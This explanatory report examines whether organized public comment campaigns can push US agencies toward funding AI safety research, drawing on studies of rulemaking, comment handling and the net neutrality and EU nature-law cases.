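# Can organized comment campaigns shift government research agendas toward AI safety?

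## What is a comment campaign, and who decides what research a government funds?

A comment campaign is an organized effort to have many people or groups send a government body written comments on the same matter. Governments invite comments before they issue a regulation, a strategy or a research plan, and advocacy groups, companies and trade associations organize their supporters to reply. In the United States, most federal agencies collect the replies on Regulations.gov, a website that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Each proceeding there has a docket, a public file of the notice and the comments on it.

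Groups concerned about advanced AI have reason to try comment campaigns, since governments fund some AI safety research and sending a comment takes little time or money. This research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable. Whether comments can lead to more of it depends on what officials are required to do with them and whether the officials who read them control any funding.

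Commenting has grown since it moved online. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted about 46,000 published comments a year on rulemaking dockets between 2000 and 2007, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A few dockets with very large, mobilized responses drive these totals, and few proposals draw 100,000 comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, warn that a high count can hide the handful of comments with information that would improve a rule.

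### From the web form to the official's desk

A 2026 campaign over research grants shows the route a comment takes. In May the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, proposed a rule that would let political appointees choose which grant proposals to approve. Panels of expert reviewers now have that role, as Scientific American reported, and scientific societies asked their members to comment on the proposal. A biologist who decides to object can find the docket number and an advocacy group's case against the rule in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Public Comment Guide* (2026).

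Before August 2025, she might have typed her comment into a form on a group's own website. GSA had built a tool that sent such comments straight to the docket, and its officials said the tool would help membership organizations file in bulk. The agency switched it off on August 8, 2025. In *No Comment*, written for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had used the tool, Skerry accused the administration of shutting down public input. Harvard EELP noted in *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) that people could still file directly on Regulations.gov. GSA's instructions for developers still explain how an organization registers to post comments, so the tool may have returned since.

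The biologist goes to Regulations.gov and either pastes in a letter that the group drafted or writes her own. A pasted letter is a mass comment, one of many identical or nearly identical texts from the same source. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Tech Policy Press found that form letters made up about 16 percent of the roughly 51,000 comments on the grants rule that were on the site by July 9, and traced them to 210 campaigns. It took the low share as a sign of a grassroots response. But a person who writes her own comment may still have done so because a group asked her to. Judge-Lord, a political scientist, argues in *Public Pressure* that organizations mobilize nearly all comments, and do so to support more sophisticated lobbying.

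Groups also run comment campaigns for reasons that have little to do with the rule. Halpern (2014), then a manager at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy* that groups use campaigns to find supporters who might later speak at a hearing or meet a legislator, and to warn political appointees that people are watching.

For *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how ten agencies that receive large numbers of comments handle them. It surveyed 52 of their program offices, the units responsible for regulations. Staff first identify duplicates, post comments and pass them on. Subject-matter experts in the program office then analyze the comments, often by issue, and consider whether the proposal should change. Finally, the agency writes its responses, normally in the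 preamble to the final rule.

So a specialist usually reads the comments, not a political appointee. Who sent a comment can still make a small difference. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration recheck comments from selected trade associations and patient groups to make sure they haven't missed an issue. The Labor Department flags any comment from a member of Congress, and when it chooses to name several commenters who made the same suggestion, it lists first the one with the strongest or most detailed discussion.

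In a follow-up, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), 49 of the 52 offices said that comments had led to substantive changes in at least some final rules between 2013 and 2017, including 24 that said this of most or all their rules. The offices were describing their own conduct, though, and their answers do not separate the effect of a campaign from the effect of one good letter.

### What happens to duplicates

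Agencies differ in how they handle identical letters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one copy to represent the rest. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that EPA received 121,798 comments on its Waters of the United States rule, whose comment period closed in October 2026, and posted 2,095. EPA posted 47 letters to represent whole campaigns, which probably explains much of the gap.

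Agencies also count comments differently. The Labor Department counts a letter with many signatures as one comment, but if each signer sends the letter separately, it counts every copy. EPA counts every signature. Personal additions to a form letter can also be lost. On one docket at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, GAO found that staff had entered more than 37,000 duplicates under their senders' names but attached the same copy of one person's letter to each. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that they post a duplicate separately if it contains its own argument.

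The comment totals on the website may also be unreliable. Until September 4, 2026, the comment form let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket and raised its count from 310 to over a million by the next day. The OMB grants docket still shows 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted. Reporters and campaigners repeated the larger number. McKenzie (2026), covering the rule for the American Institute of Physics, reported nearly half a million comments, and Koeppel (2026), writing for the Planetary Society in *What happens now that comments have been submitted*, cited a similar figure as evidence of how damaging the proposal was.

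A large batch of comments can be legitimate. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, distinguishes three kinds of comments. Mass comments are those that members of the public submit in large volumes, including organized batches of identical text. Computer-generated comments are those whose substance comes from software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them. Because these definitions depend on different facts (how many comments there are, what wrote them, and whose name is on them), a single comment can meet all three.

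The Conference treated mass comments mainly as a processing problem, and warned that the other two kinds may mislead an agency. It suggested software that groups duplicates, and said that an agency which posts only one example should still report the full total. It took no position on how much weight, if any, the number of comments should carry. Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, who had written the report behind this advice, said in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) that they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to rulemaking. Astroturf, where a sponsor hides behind apparently spontaneous support, can fall outside all three definitions, since real people may sign letters without knowing who paid for them.

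### Proposed rules and requests for information

The biologist's comment on the grants rule has some legal force because OMB was using notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, considers the relevant ones, and explains the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts also expect it to respond to significant comments. GAO summarizes the case law as defining these as comments that raise a relevant point and would require a change in the proposal if true or if adopted. If someone challenges the final rule, a court can strike it down for ignoring such a comment, so agency lawyers have a practical reason to see that good arguments are answered.

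The duty, however, concerns arguments, regardless of how many people make them. The official tips for commenters on Regulations.gov state that "the comment process is not a vote." An agency may give one response to thousands of identical letters, and Marcum and Paine note that nothing in the Act requires it to consider how many comments it receives.

Judge-Lord's glossary, *List of Key Terms*, distinguishes technical from political information. Technical information, such as data, analysis and legal argument, can change an official's beliefs about what a policy will do. Political information concerns how many people care, how strongly, and who they are. A mass comment supplies mostly political information, which the law leaves officials free to weigh heavily or disregard.

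A request for information (RFI) is a notice in which a government body asks the public for facts and ideas, usually before it has proposed anything. Because an RFI proposes no rule, the Act's duties to consider and respond to comments do not apply, even though it can look just like a proposed rule to a commenter, with a page on the same website, a deadline and a text box. Officials may read every reply carefully, but if they ignored them all, a commenter would ordinarily have no claim in court. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) committed officials only to letting the replies "inform" their work on the R&D plan.

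Most decisions about research money lack these protections. The Act exempts matters relating to grants and contracts from notice and comment, so an agency can generally pick its research topics without proposing a rule. OMB's grants proposal is an exception, but it concerns who approves projects, not which subjects should get money. Agencies pay attention to comments in rulemaking partly because they could be sued, so findings about rulemaking should carry less weight when applied to a research plan. An RFI does give commenters one advantage, because it usually comes before officials have committed themselves to a text.

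### Who sets the US research agenda

A government's research agenda is the set of topics it says it will fund, together with the programs and money for those topics. In the United States, no single office controls the agenda.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and leads the writing of national research strategies, but it funds almost no research itself. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) coordinates the agencies that pay for computing research, and its national office runs requests for information (RFIs) on OSTP's behalf. A comment on a national AI research plan therefore goes to people who draft plans but cannot award grants.

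OMB has a more direct role in funding because it reviews what each agency wants to spend and assembles the president's annual budget request. OMB and OSTP also usually send agencies a joint yearly memo on research priorities, and agencies that want their requests approved have good reason to follow its priorities.

Congress then decides the amounts through appropriations, the annual laws that let agencies spend. Legislators can give an agency more or less than the president asked for, and the committees' accompanying reports often direct the agency toward particular topics. RFIs play no part in this process, so a group that wants a line in an appropriations bill has to persuade committee members and their staff.

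Program managers turn the money into projects. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly supports university research, they write calls for proposals, convene outside reviewers and recommend awards. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a manager typically stays for only a few years, designs a program around a technical goal, gets the leadership's approval and selects the teams. A DARPA manager who cares about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, could start a program on it even if no national plan encouraged it. A plan can also endorse interpretability for years without anyone at an agency taking it up.

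OMB's proposed rule would give part of this discretion to political appointees, so a campaign would then have a different audience to persuade. Congress has blocked the rule until December 11, 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (AIBS, 2026), an appeal from a biologists' association. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF had planned to align its own grantmaking with the proposal anyway, but backed off in November.

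### What would count as success

A campaign for more AI safety research can succeed at three levels. The easiest is getting the government's strategy to name the topic as a priority. Getting a funded program is harder, because an agency has to commit money and staff. The hardest is getting additional research, meaning work that scientists would not otherwise have done.

A gain at one level might not carry over to the next. A strategy can call for more robust AI systems in a year when Congress cuts the budget for that work. An agency can meet a new priority by relabeling grants it already makes, and a new program can fund studies that a company or foundation would have paid for anyway. Only additional research makes AI systems safer, but that is the level outsiders can observe least well, so most evidence about campaigns concerns the wording of plans.

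At every level, an agency's response to a comment can be procedural or substantive. It is procedural if the agency acknowledges or answers the comment, and substantive if the agency changes its decision in the direction the commenter asked. Judge-Lord also distinguishes lobbying success, which means that a group got the outcome it sought, from lobbying influence, which means that its efforts caused the outcome. Campaigners tend to blur this distinction. A group that asks for what officials already intended to do will succeed without having influenced the decision.

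The grants rule shows how hard the two are to tell apart. The scientists who wrote against it have what they wanted so far, since the rule is not in force. But Congress blocked it, not OMB, and scientific societies were also lobbying Congress. The comments may have convinced legislators that voters cared, or legislators may have responded to direct appeals or to their own dislike of the proposal. Crediting the comments would require a comparison, such as a record of what legislators intended before the comment period or a similar proposal that drew no campaign.

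## Do large numbers of comments change what agencies decide?

*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) looked for an effect of comment volume by comparing the changes commenters requested with the changes EPA made. EPA attracts more mass comments than most agencies and labels them on its dockets. The study covered 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules from 2012 to 2017, an average of almost 50 per rule, with each campaign defined as one organization's batch of identical or nearly identical letters. EPA mentioned campaigns in its official responses, but cited them at lower rates than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes commenters had requested, and they were even less likely to match requests from campaigns.

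Prasad, one of the study's four authors, published more detailed figures from an earlier version in October 2019. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared 720 campaigns with 417 group comments on 21 proposed rules from 2012 to 2016. Group comments are the longer submissions that companies and organizations write themselves. EPA acknowledged 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the group comments, which is no real difference on the simplest test of procedural response. But it cited a group comment 14 times on average and a campaign only three times. The typical campaign letter ran to 223 words, and EPA cited longer comments more often, so some of the gap may exist only because a long comment makes more points that need an answer.

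To measure substantive response, the team looked for requests about five features of each rule: who must comply, which substances or activities it covers, how strict the pollution limits are, when the deadlines fall, and what companies must monitor and report. They then checked whether the final rule changed as the commenter wanted. In this earlier version, requests and changes matched 42 percent of the time for group comments and 26 percent for campaigns.

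The two kinds of commenter asked for different things, however. Environmental groups sponsored 411 of the 691 campaigns in Prasad's table of sponsors, and such campaigns mostly demanded stricter rules. Companies wanted lighter requirements or later deadlines, which an agency may find easier to grant. The 16-point gap could reflect what people asked for as much as how they asked. Even when an agency's change matched a comment, the comment may not have caused it. Balla and colleagues warned in 2019, when they presented the earlier version, that their data could not provide definitive evidence of direct influence.

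They attribute the pattern to the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consider "relevant matter", because form letters contain little of it. Balla said on the Regulatory Transparency Project's podcast *Deep Dive Episode 151* that this legal duty generally outweighs politics in rulemaking, though he called the research on whether comments matter "a bit mixed."

If the legal explanation is right, the EPA figures are a poor guide to how agencies treat comments on a research plan. The duty to consider comments doesn't apply to an RFI, so officials have less reason to favor long technical comments or to acknowledge a campaign at all. The response rate would likely be well below 81 percent.

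### Form letters as part of a larger effort

Judge-Lord objects to the comparison itself. The Sierra Club, a large environmental organization, has lawyers who write long comments and a digital team that writes form letters for supporters to send. Officials will cite the lawyers more often. But the letters are meant to give the lawyers more influence, so Judge-Lord thinks researchers should treat the two as one lobbying effort and compare the lawyers' success when thousands of letters support them with their success when none do. He also points out that if 40 allied groups each send a batch of letters with the same demands, Balla and colleagues count 40 campaigns, although the groups will win or lose together.

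In *Policy Influence*, a chapter of his dissertation, Judge-Lord therefore scored whole lobbying coalitions, meaning all the organizations and officials seeking the same outcome on a rule. He drew 31 proposed rules at random from those with both a mass comment campaign and a final rule, and added 45 rules on which the same organizations had commented without a campaign. The sample covered 36 agencies, whereas most earlier work had looked only at EPA.

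He and his research assistants recorded what each organization wanted and compared it with what changed between the proposed and final rules. A coalition scored 2 if it got most of what it asked for and −2 if the rule moved decidedly the other way. Requests to leave a provision alone also counted, which matters because many campaigns defend a proposal. A coalition counted as having a campaign if it generated at least 100 form letters.

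Two of Judge-Lord's examples show how the scoring works. For the 2015 Waters of the United States rule, 15 environmental organizations mobilized 943,931 comments supporting the proposal, alongside a 69-page technical comment from the Natural Resources Defense Council. The final rule kept the protections they cared about most and added a few, but made smaller changes than they wanted, and Judge-Lord gave them a 1. On an earlier EPA rule about fine particles in the air, a coalition of three organizations led by the environmental law group Earthjustice supported the proposal without any mass comments. EPA adopted the main change but let states delay it, and Judge-Lord gave this coalition a 1 as well.

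### The numbers for 228 coalitions

Judge-Lord next ran a regression on 228 coalitions to estimate how the success score varies with one feature of a coalition while the other measured features stay the same. He included agency and president fixed effects, which give each agency and each president a separate baseline. Without them, a campaign might look ineffective only because it targeted an agency that rarely changes its proposals.

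He also sorted coalitions into private-interest ones, which businesses usually lead, and public-interest ones, which are mostly nonprofits and governments. The main estimates from his first model follow.

| Feature of the coalition | Difference in success score | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign by a private-interest coalition | 0.448 | 0.341 |
| Additional difference if the campaigning coalition is public-interest | −1.490 | 0.513 |
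| Public-interest coalition without a campaign | 0.388 | 0.258 |
| Supports the proposed rule | 1.505 | 0.332 |
| Log of the number of organizations | 0.284 | 0.112 |

These standard errors come from Judge-Lord's table, and some differ from those in his text. As a rule of thumb, if an estimate is less than twice its standard error, the true effect could easily be zero.

Private-interest coalitions that ran campaigns scored 0.448 points higher than comparable coalitions that did not, but this difference fails that test. For public-interest coalitions, adding the second row gives a difference of 0.448 − 1.490 = −1.042. Environmental, consumer and civil rights groups that ran campaigns therefore scored about one point lower than comparable groups that did not, on a scale that spans four points.

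Judge-Lord reports no standard error for that sum. A second model, which sorts coalitions by whether businesses make up most of their members, provides a rough check. Its campaign estimate for coalitions without a business majority is −0.673, with a standard error of 0.256. The association is still negative with these categories, but weaker.

The positive estimate for private interests becomes negative in the second model, where the figure for business-majority coalitions is −0.673 + 0.238 = −0.435. Only 11 private-interest coalitions in the coded sample ran a campaign, which is too few to support strong conclusions. Judge-Lord calls the evidence for business campaigns mixed.

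He also ran models that used the number of comments instead of a yes-or-no measure. In those models, success falls and then rises as a campaign grows, and the net association stays negative until about a million comments. Perhaps, as he suggests, officials learn something new about public opinion only from enormous campaigns. But few coalitions reach that size, so the upturn is based on a handful of cases.

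Supporting the proposed rule predicts success much better than a campaign does. Supporters scored 1.5 points higher than opponents. Part of the gap arises because agencies often finalize a rule unchanged, which counts as success for everyone who supported the draft. Officials are also more receptive to people who share their aims. And because the sample includes only finalized rules, it omits the opponents' biggest victories, which are the proposals that agencies withdrew.

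Larger coalitions, measured by the number of organizations rather than letters, also have higher predicted scores. If the log is natural, a coalition with ten times as many organizations has a predicted score 0.284 × 2.303 ≈ 0.65 points higher. Going from five organizations to 50 is thus associated with a bit less than half the advantage of supporting the proposal. But the association became much weaker when Judge-Lord left out organizations that lobbied alone. Organizations may also prefer to join coalitions that look likely to win.

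Judge-Lord also compared each group with itself across the rules it commented on, to address the concern that groups that run campaigns are simply weaker lobbyists. The gap between public-interest and private-interest campaigns remained, at −1.17 points (standard error 0.34). When he split the results by president, the gap was close to zero under Obama (0.20, standard error 0.77) and about −1.8 under Trump. Most of the campaigning groups in the sample were on the political left, and they lost many fights during Trump's first term.

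### Why a campaign probably doesn't cost a coalition a point

Sending letters probably did not make agencies a full point less willing to help. Judge-Lord's explanation is selection, meaning that coalitions decide when to campaign based on their chances. A business has little reason to pay for a campaign unless it expects the campaign to work. A membership group also gains supporters and donations from a campaign, so it may campaign hardest on a rule it expects to lose. The data would then include many losing campaigns even if none of them did any harm.

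Judge-Lord's controls don't solve this problem because they can adjust for the agency, the president and the side a coalition took, but not for what the organizers privately thought of their chances. A causal estimate would need campaigns that started for reasons unrelated to the odds of winning. For example, a study could compare similar rules where chance decided which one got the letters.

The design probably misses some real influence in two other ways. Officials who expect a campaign may adjust the proposal before they publish it, and his method captures only changes made afterward. And when a coalition asked for both new wording and something like a longer comment period, he scored the request for new wording, which is harder to win.

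Judge-Lord's other explanation for the difference between business and public-interest campaigns is that officials learn most from signals they don't expect. They have seen many letters from environmental groups and may already assume that the public supports environmental protection. He found that a few large national advocacy groups mobilize almost all the comments, so the senders are often familiar. A large response for a cause officials had thought narrow might make them reconsider. This could apply to AI safety, which has little history of mass commenting, but his data cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of selection.

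These results make it hard to believe that campaigns have a large positive effect, at least on the high-profile rules that dominate the sample, but I would not read them as evidence that campaigns backfire.

### Reaching the agency through Congress

A campaign might also work through Congress, even if it persuades no one at the agency. Members of Congress can cut an agency's budget or overturn its rules, and they care what voters think. Judge-Lord describes an apparent example, the Do Not Call rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in the early 2000s to curb telemarketing. FTC officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to kill the rule. Then thousands of people, many encouraged by consumer groups, wrote in support. Officials later told him that the response had "scared off" those legislators, and Congress later wrote the FTC's authority into law.

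To see whether this happens regularly, he counted the legislators who supported or opposed each of 147 coalitions with more than one member. Among private-interest coalitions, a campaign was associated with roughly twice as many supportive legislators. The coefficient is 0.771 with a standard error of 0.373, which he marks as statistically significant in his table but describes as not significant in the text. Among public-interest coalitions, the increase was only about a fifth. Campaigns were also associated with fewer opposing legislators, but that estimate could easily be due to chance.

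Judge-Lord's results do not show that legislators' support in turn makes coalitions more successful. Each additional supportive legislator was associated with a success score only 0.008 points higher, with a standard error of 0.023, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of campaigns through Congress was slightly negative (−0.08) and not significant. Judge-Lord nonetheless writes in his abstract that coalitions with more legislators on their side are more successful, a claim that neither his tables nor the within-group comparison supports.

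So the Do Not Call story may be true but unusual. Either way, counting letters from legislators would miss why that campaign worked, because the legislators who mattered were the ones who decided to keep quiet.

Because Congress sets research funding, comments passed on to legislators could matter more for funding than for rules. Some campaigns collect zip codes so that they can forward each letter to the sender's own representative.

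### Comments as political cover

Potter, a political scientist, suggested a more modest role for campaigns in Brookings' *More than spam?* (2017). Officials who already want to do something controversial can point to the comments when opponents attack them. In 2011, an EPA official defended a clean air rule before a Republican-led House committee by citing more than 800,000 supportive comments, about two-thirds of which came from campaigns. President Trump similarly mentioned the opposition of farmers and ranchers when he began repealing the Waters of the United States rule. Farm groups and others had organized 47 campaigns against that rule, with more than 27,000 commenters.

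Potter's data on EPA suggest that campaigns are well suited to this role. She examined 359 proposed rules from 2007 to 2014 and found at least one campaign on 57 of them. In 57 percent of the campaigns, supporters simply asked EPA to finalize what it had proposed. Only a quarter of advocacy groups' campaigns mentioned a specific part of the rule, compared with 45 percent of industry's. An agency head can use a letter that says "I value clean air" to answer a hostile question, even though it won't help an engineer choose an emissions limit.

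She says she cannot tell from her data whether campaigns affect the final rule. Political cover is also hard to detect with the methods described so far. If comments keep officials from weakening a rule under pressure, the text doesn't change between the proposal and the final version. Judge-Lord would score this as a success for the coalition that supported the rule, but he couldn't tell whether the rule had ever been in danger.

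Comments might also give agency policies some protection in court. Judge-Lord is now studying Supreme Court cases about agency policies from 1980 to 2024. *How Public Participation Shapes Policy Outcomes in the Supreme Court* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) reports preliminary findings that policies may fare better in court when diverse people and groups took part. The analysis isn't finished, and the pattern may simply reflect judges favoring popular policies. The findings also have little bearing on research plans, which rarely end up in court. For those plans, it matters more whether comments help managers defend their programs to Congress, since the manager of an unusual program may have to justify its budget every year.

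### The US net neutrality rule

Campaigners often cite cases where a huge number of comments came before the decision they wanted. The best-known American example concerns net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. In 2014, after a court sent back its earlier rules, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), chaired by Tom Wheeler, proposed rebuilding them on a fairly narrow legal basis. Campaign groups wanted it to regulate broadband under Title II, the part of communications law that covers telephone companies.

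By July, an organizer quoted in eWEEK's *FCC Window for Net Neutrality Comments Closes, With a Bang* was citing nearly a million supporters of net neutrality. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, analyzed the first wave of comments and found that opponents of regulation accounted for only about 5 percent of the form letters, according to Latin Post's *Vast Majority of Open Internet Comments to FCC Were Pro Net Neutrality* (2014). Opponents organized a large campaign later that year. The law firm Perkins Coie puts the final total at four million comments, then a record for the FCC, and describes them as overwhelmingly in favor of the rules. In February 2015 the FCC adopted Title II.

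Faris, Roberts and colleagues (2016) concluded that the campaign's diverse network of groups and media played a pivotal role in changing the FCC's policy on net neutrality. They mapped more than 15,600 online stories on the subject, along with data from Twitter and Google searches, and found that supporters had won the online debate and used that to mobilize people. Their data are good evidence of who won the argument online, but weaker evidence of why the commissioners voted as they did.

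Senate Republicans instead attributed the FCC's decision largely to President Obama's public statement on November 10, 2014, which urged the agency to adopt the strongest possible rules and treat broadband as a utility. GigaLaw's *Republican Report Says FCC Followed Obama on Net Neutrality* (2016) summarizes their report. Wheeler replied that his contacts with the White House were not unusual, as Next TV's *GOP* reported.

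Both explanations could be partly right. Obama spoke after most of the comments had arrived, and the campaign may have influenced the FCC's decision indirectly by persuading him that the issue was worth a fight with the cable companies. But he had supported net neutrality since his first presidential campaign, and the FCC had a Democratic majority, so he might have made the same statement with a tenth as many comments.

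In 2017, the FCC repealed the rules despite strong opposition in the comments. Ajit Pai, a new chairman who had voted against the 2015 rules, proposed the repeal, and the FCC received more than 21 million comments. Many were fake, so the total is close to meaningless, but the unique comments are more informative. Free Press, which campaigned against the repeal, cited a study funded by internet providers in which 98.5 percent of the people who wrote unique comments wanted to keep the rules.

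The agency, the issue and the apparent balance of opinion among people who wrote their own comments were the same in both years, but the party in control had changed. This fits Judge-Lord's results by president. *How Do Advocacy Campaigns Affect Policy?* (Alderman and Judge-Lord 2025), a small study of one FTC rule on health data, also suggests that administrations respond to public pressure when it agrees with their own leanings. Comments clearly weren't enough to stop an unsympathetic FCC, though the four million sent in 2014 may have encouraged a sympathetic one to go further than its chairman had planned.

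### The EU review of its nature laws

The European case began in 2014, when the new president of the European Commission, Jean-Claude Juncker, asked his environment commissioner to review the Birds and Habitats Directives, the EU's main nature laws, and to consider merging them into a more modern law. Environmental groups feared that this would weaken protection. When the Commission opened a public consultation in 2015, the groups launched Nature Alert, a campaign that let supporters submit answers they had already filled in for them.

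The Commission received more than 550,000 replies, a record at the time, and over 500,000 of them came through Nature Alert. In December 2016 it announced that the directives were fit for purpose and that it would keep their text unchanged and work on enforcing them better, as the campaign had asked.

But the directives had other powerful defenders. The European Parliament voted by a large majority in early 2016 against revising them, and environment ministers from several member states wrote to the Commission in their defense. An expert evaluation ordered by the Commission also found that the laws worked where governments applied them properly. Any of these might have been enough to save the directives without the campaign. The campaign may also have encouraged some of the politicians to speak up, in which case it deserves part of the credit for their influence. It is also unclear how determined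 the Commission was to change the laws, since it had asked for a review but never published a proposal to weaken them.

The Commission asked for views before it had proposed anything, so in that respect this consultation resembles an RFI on research more closely than the American rules do. But Nature Alert asked officials to keep laws that already had defenders in government, which they could do by taking no action, whereas a campaign for more AI safety research asks officials to start something new and find the money for it.

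## Which comments do agencies act on, and does it help to comment early?

Much of the research on individual comments is about whether businesses get more of what they want. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

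Those rules date from before Regulations.gov, when far fewer people commented. Part of businesses' advantage may also come from comments that give officials information they need, such as what new equipment would cost.

Businesses seem to do better at a later stage too. OMB reviews important rules before agencies publish them, and groups can lobby its staff during the review, even after the comment period has closed. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Change was more likely when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

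### Coalitions of unlike groups

The political scientist Dwidar, however, compared coalitions with each other and found that those made up of different kinds of organizations had much more influence than others. Her example was Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union. She found no similar advantage for coalitions that were bipartisan, included businesses or had more money. The study, which she described on the Niskanen Center's podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), covered about 350 rules from about 90 agencies between 2005 and 2015. It treated groups that signed the same comment as a coalition.

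Dwidar measured influence by how much wording a comment shared with the final rule, because comments often propose exact language and agencies often copy it. She removed headings, footnotes and common words, reduced the remaining words to their stems, and compared the two texts while controlling for other factors. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas used plagiarism-detection software to measure the influence of about 2,000 comments from 2000 to 2016. They expected groups that employed former agency officials as lobbyists to have more influence, but found no evidence of this.

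Shared wording is an imperfect measure of a comment's influence. A comment and a rule may match because both quote the same law, and a comment that persuades an agency to delete a paragraph leaves no matching text. A form letter that asks for "strong protections" would score close to zero even if it changed an official's mind. These studies therefore provide some evidence about the influence of technical information but almost none about that of political information.

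Dwidar's results don't necessarily contradict the finding that businesses have an advantage. She noted that businesses were among the least active coalition builders, so most of their lobbying falls outside her comparison. Dwidar and Thomas also cite newer research that found large inequalities between rich and poor groups in rulemaking. Money probably helps, but a group with little of it may be able to make up some of the difference by finding unusual partners.

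Such partners may write a better comment together because they can catch each other's errors and know about different parts of a problem. An official may also expect less trouble from a proposal that a company and a civil liberties group both support. But the association could also come from selection, since a request that such different organizations can agree on may be an easy one to grant. On Dwidar's definition, an AI safety group, a hospital association and an insurer would be a diverse coalition, but ten AI safety organizations that sign a joint letter would not.

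### What the comment asks for

In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro sorted comments by what they requested. He identified 708 separate issues that commenters had raised about 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues. They agreed with 54 percent of requests to clarify the language and 38 percent of requests for a substantive change. Economic arguments succeeded 29 percent of the time and legal arguments 14 percent.

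Agencies turned down 65 percent of commenters who wanted stricter rules and 59 percent of those who wanted looser ones. Whether one commenter or several raised an issue made no difference to the outcome, although agencies wrote longer replies when several did.

Substantive requests succeeded 38 percent of the time, more often than a cynic would guess, but Shapiro gives two reasons to discount that figure. An agency may "over-propose", asking for more than it wants so that it can appear to give way later. It may also seek out and grant requests that don't affect the core of the rule.

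Rules also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to comments. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used language models to break EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a pollution threshold or a reporting deadline, and to match each comment to the obligations it addressed. They obtained 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 of the 36 rules they started with. EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5 percent of the others.

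That gap shrinks and becomes statistically inconclusive when Fan and Yao compare obligations within the same rule. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Rules that attract comments may simply change more throughout. Commenters addressed fewer than 6 percent of the obligations, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had mentioned. EPA revised obligations with at least one opponent about as often (62.3 percent) as those with at least one supporter (68.3 percent).

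"Revised" here includes rewording that leaves the requirement the same, and the model may have missed some relevant comments. Still, EPA revised about half of its obligations with little or no prompting from commenters. If a group asks for a change and the provision then changes, that is weak evidence that the group influenced it, unless the new text closely matches the request.

Mass comments can work when the request is narrow. In 2022, Medicare's proposed coverage decision on an Alzheimer's treatment excluded people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, came from their relatives and caregivers. Organizations had mobilized many of these commenters. The agency removed the exclusion and noted the change. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services* treats the case as an apparent exception to the findings on EPA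 campaigns. Unlike a general appeal for more research funding, these comments came from people the decision affected, and the agency could grant the request by deleting one provision.

### What former regulators say

Officials say they favor comments with technical information. Topazian, McGinty and Hearne surveyed 115 former EPA regulators for *Understanding the Factors That Impact Federal Rulemaking* (2024). Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues report in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) that the respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An official told Dwidar in an interview that the most useful comments "make detailed arguments with supporting evidence."

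These answers show what officials believe a good comment looks like. They are weaker evidence of what influences an agency, because experts may not notice, or may not like to admit, that political pressure affected them.

### Why agencies cite comments they reject

A citation can be weak evidence that an agency took a comment seriously, although many studies use it as a sign of this. Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the results, agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

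Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. For example, a trade association might send EPA 80 pages arguing that a rule's cost estimate is too low. To protect the rule in court, EPA would describe the argument and explain why it disagrees, then do the same for each table the association disputes. EPA would cite the association a dozen times without changing the rule.

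In a 2025 essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, Levin describes the duty to respond to comments as part of the considerable interpretation that courts and agencies have added to the Administrative Procedure Act's sparse text over eight decades. Shapiro's figures are consistent with this, since legal objections received the longest replies of any kind of comment, though agencies agreed with them least often.

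Commenters don't need to mention a lawsuit for this to work. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, found that commenters on high-stakes financial rules rarely threatened to involve the courts or Congress, and that most comments supplied information. The agency's lawyers presumably know which commenters can afford to sue.

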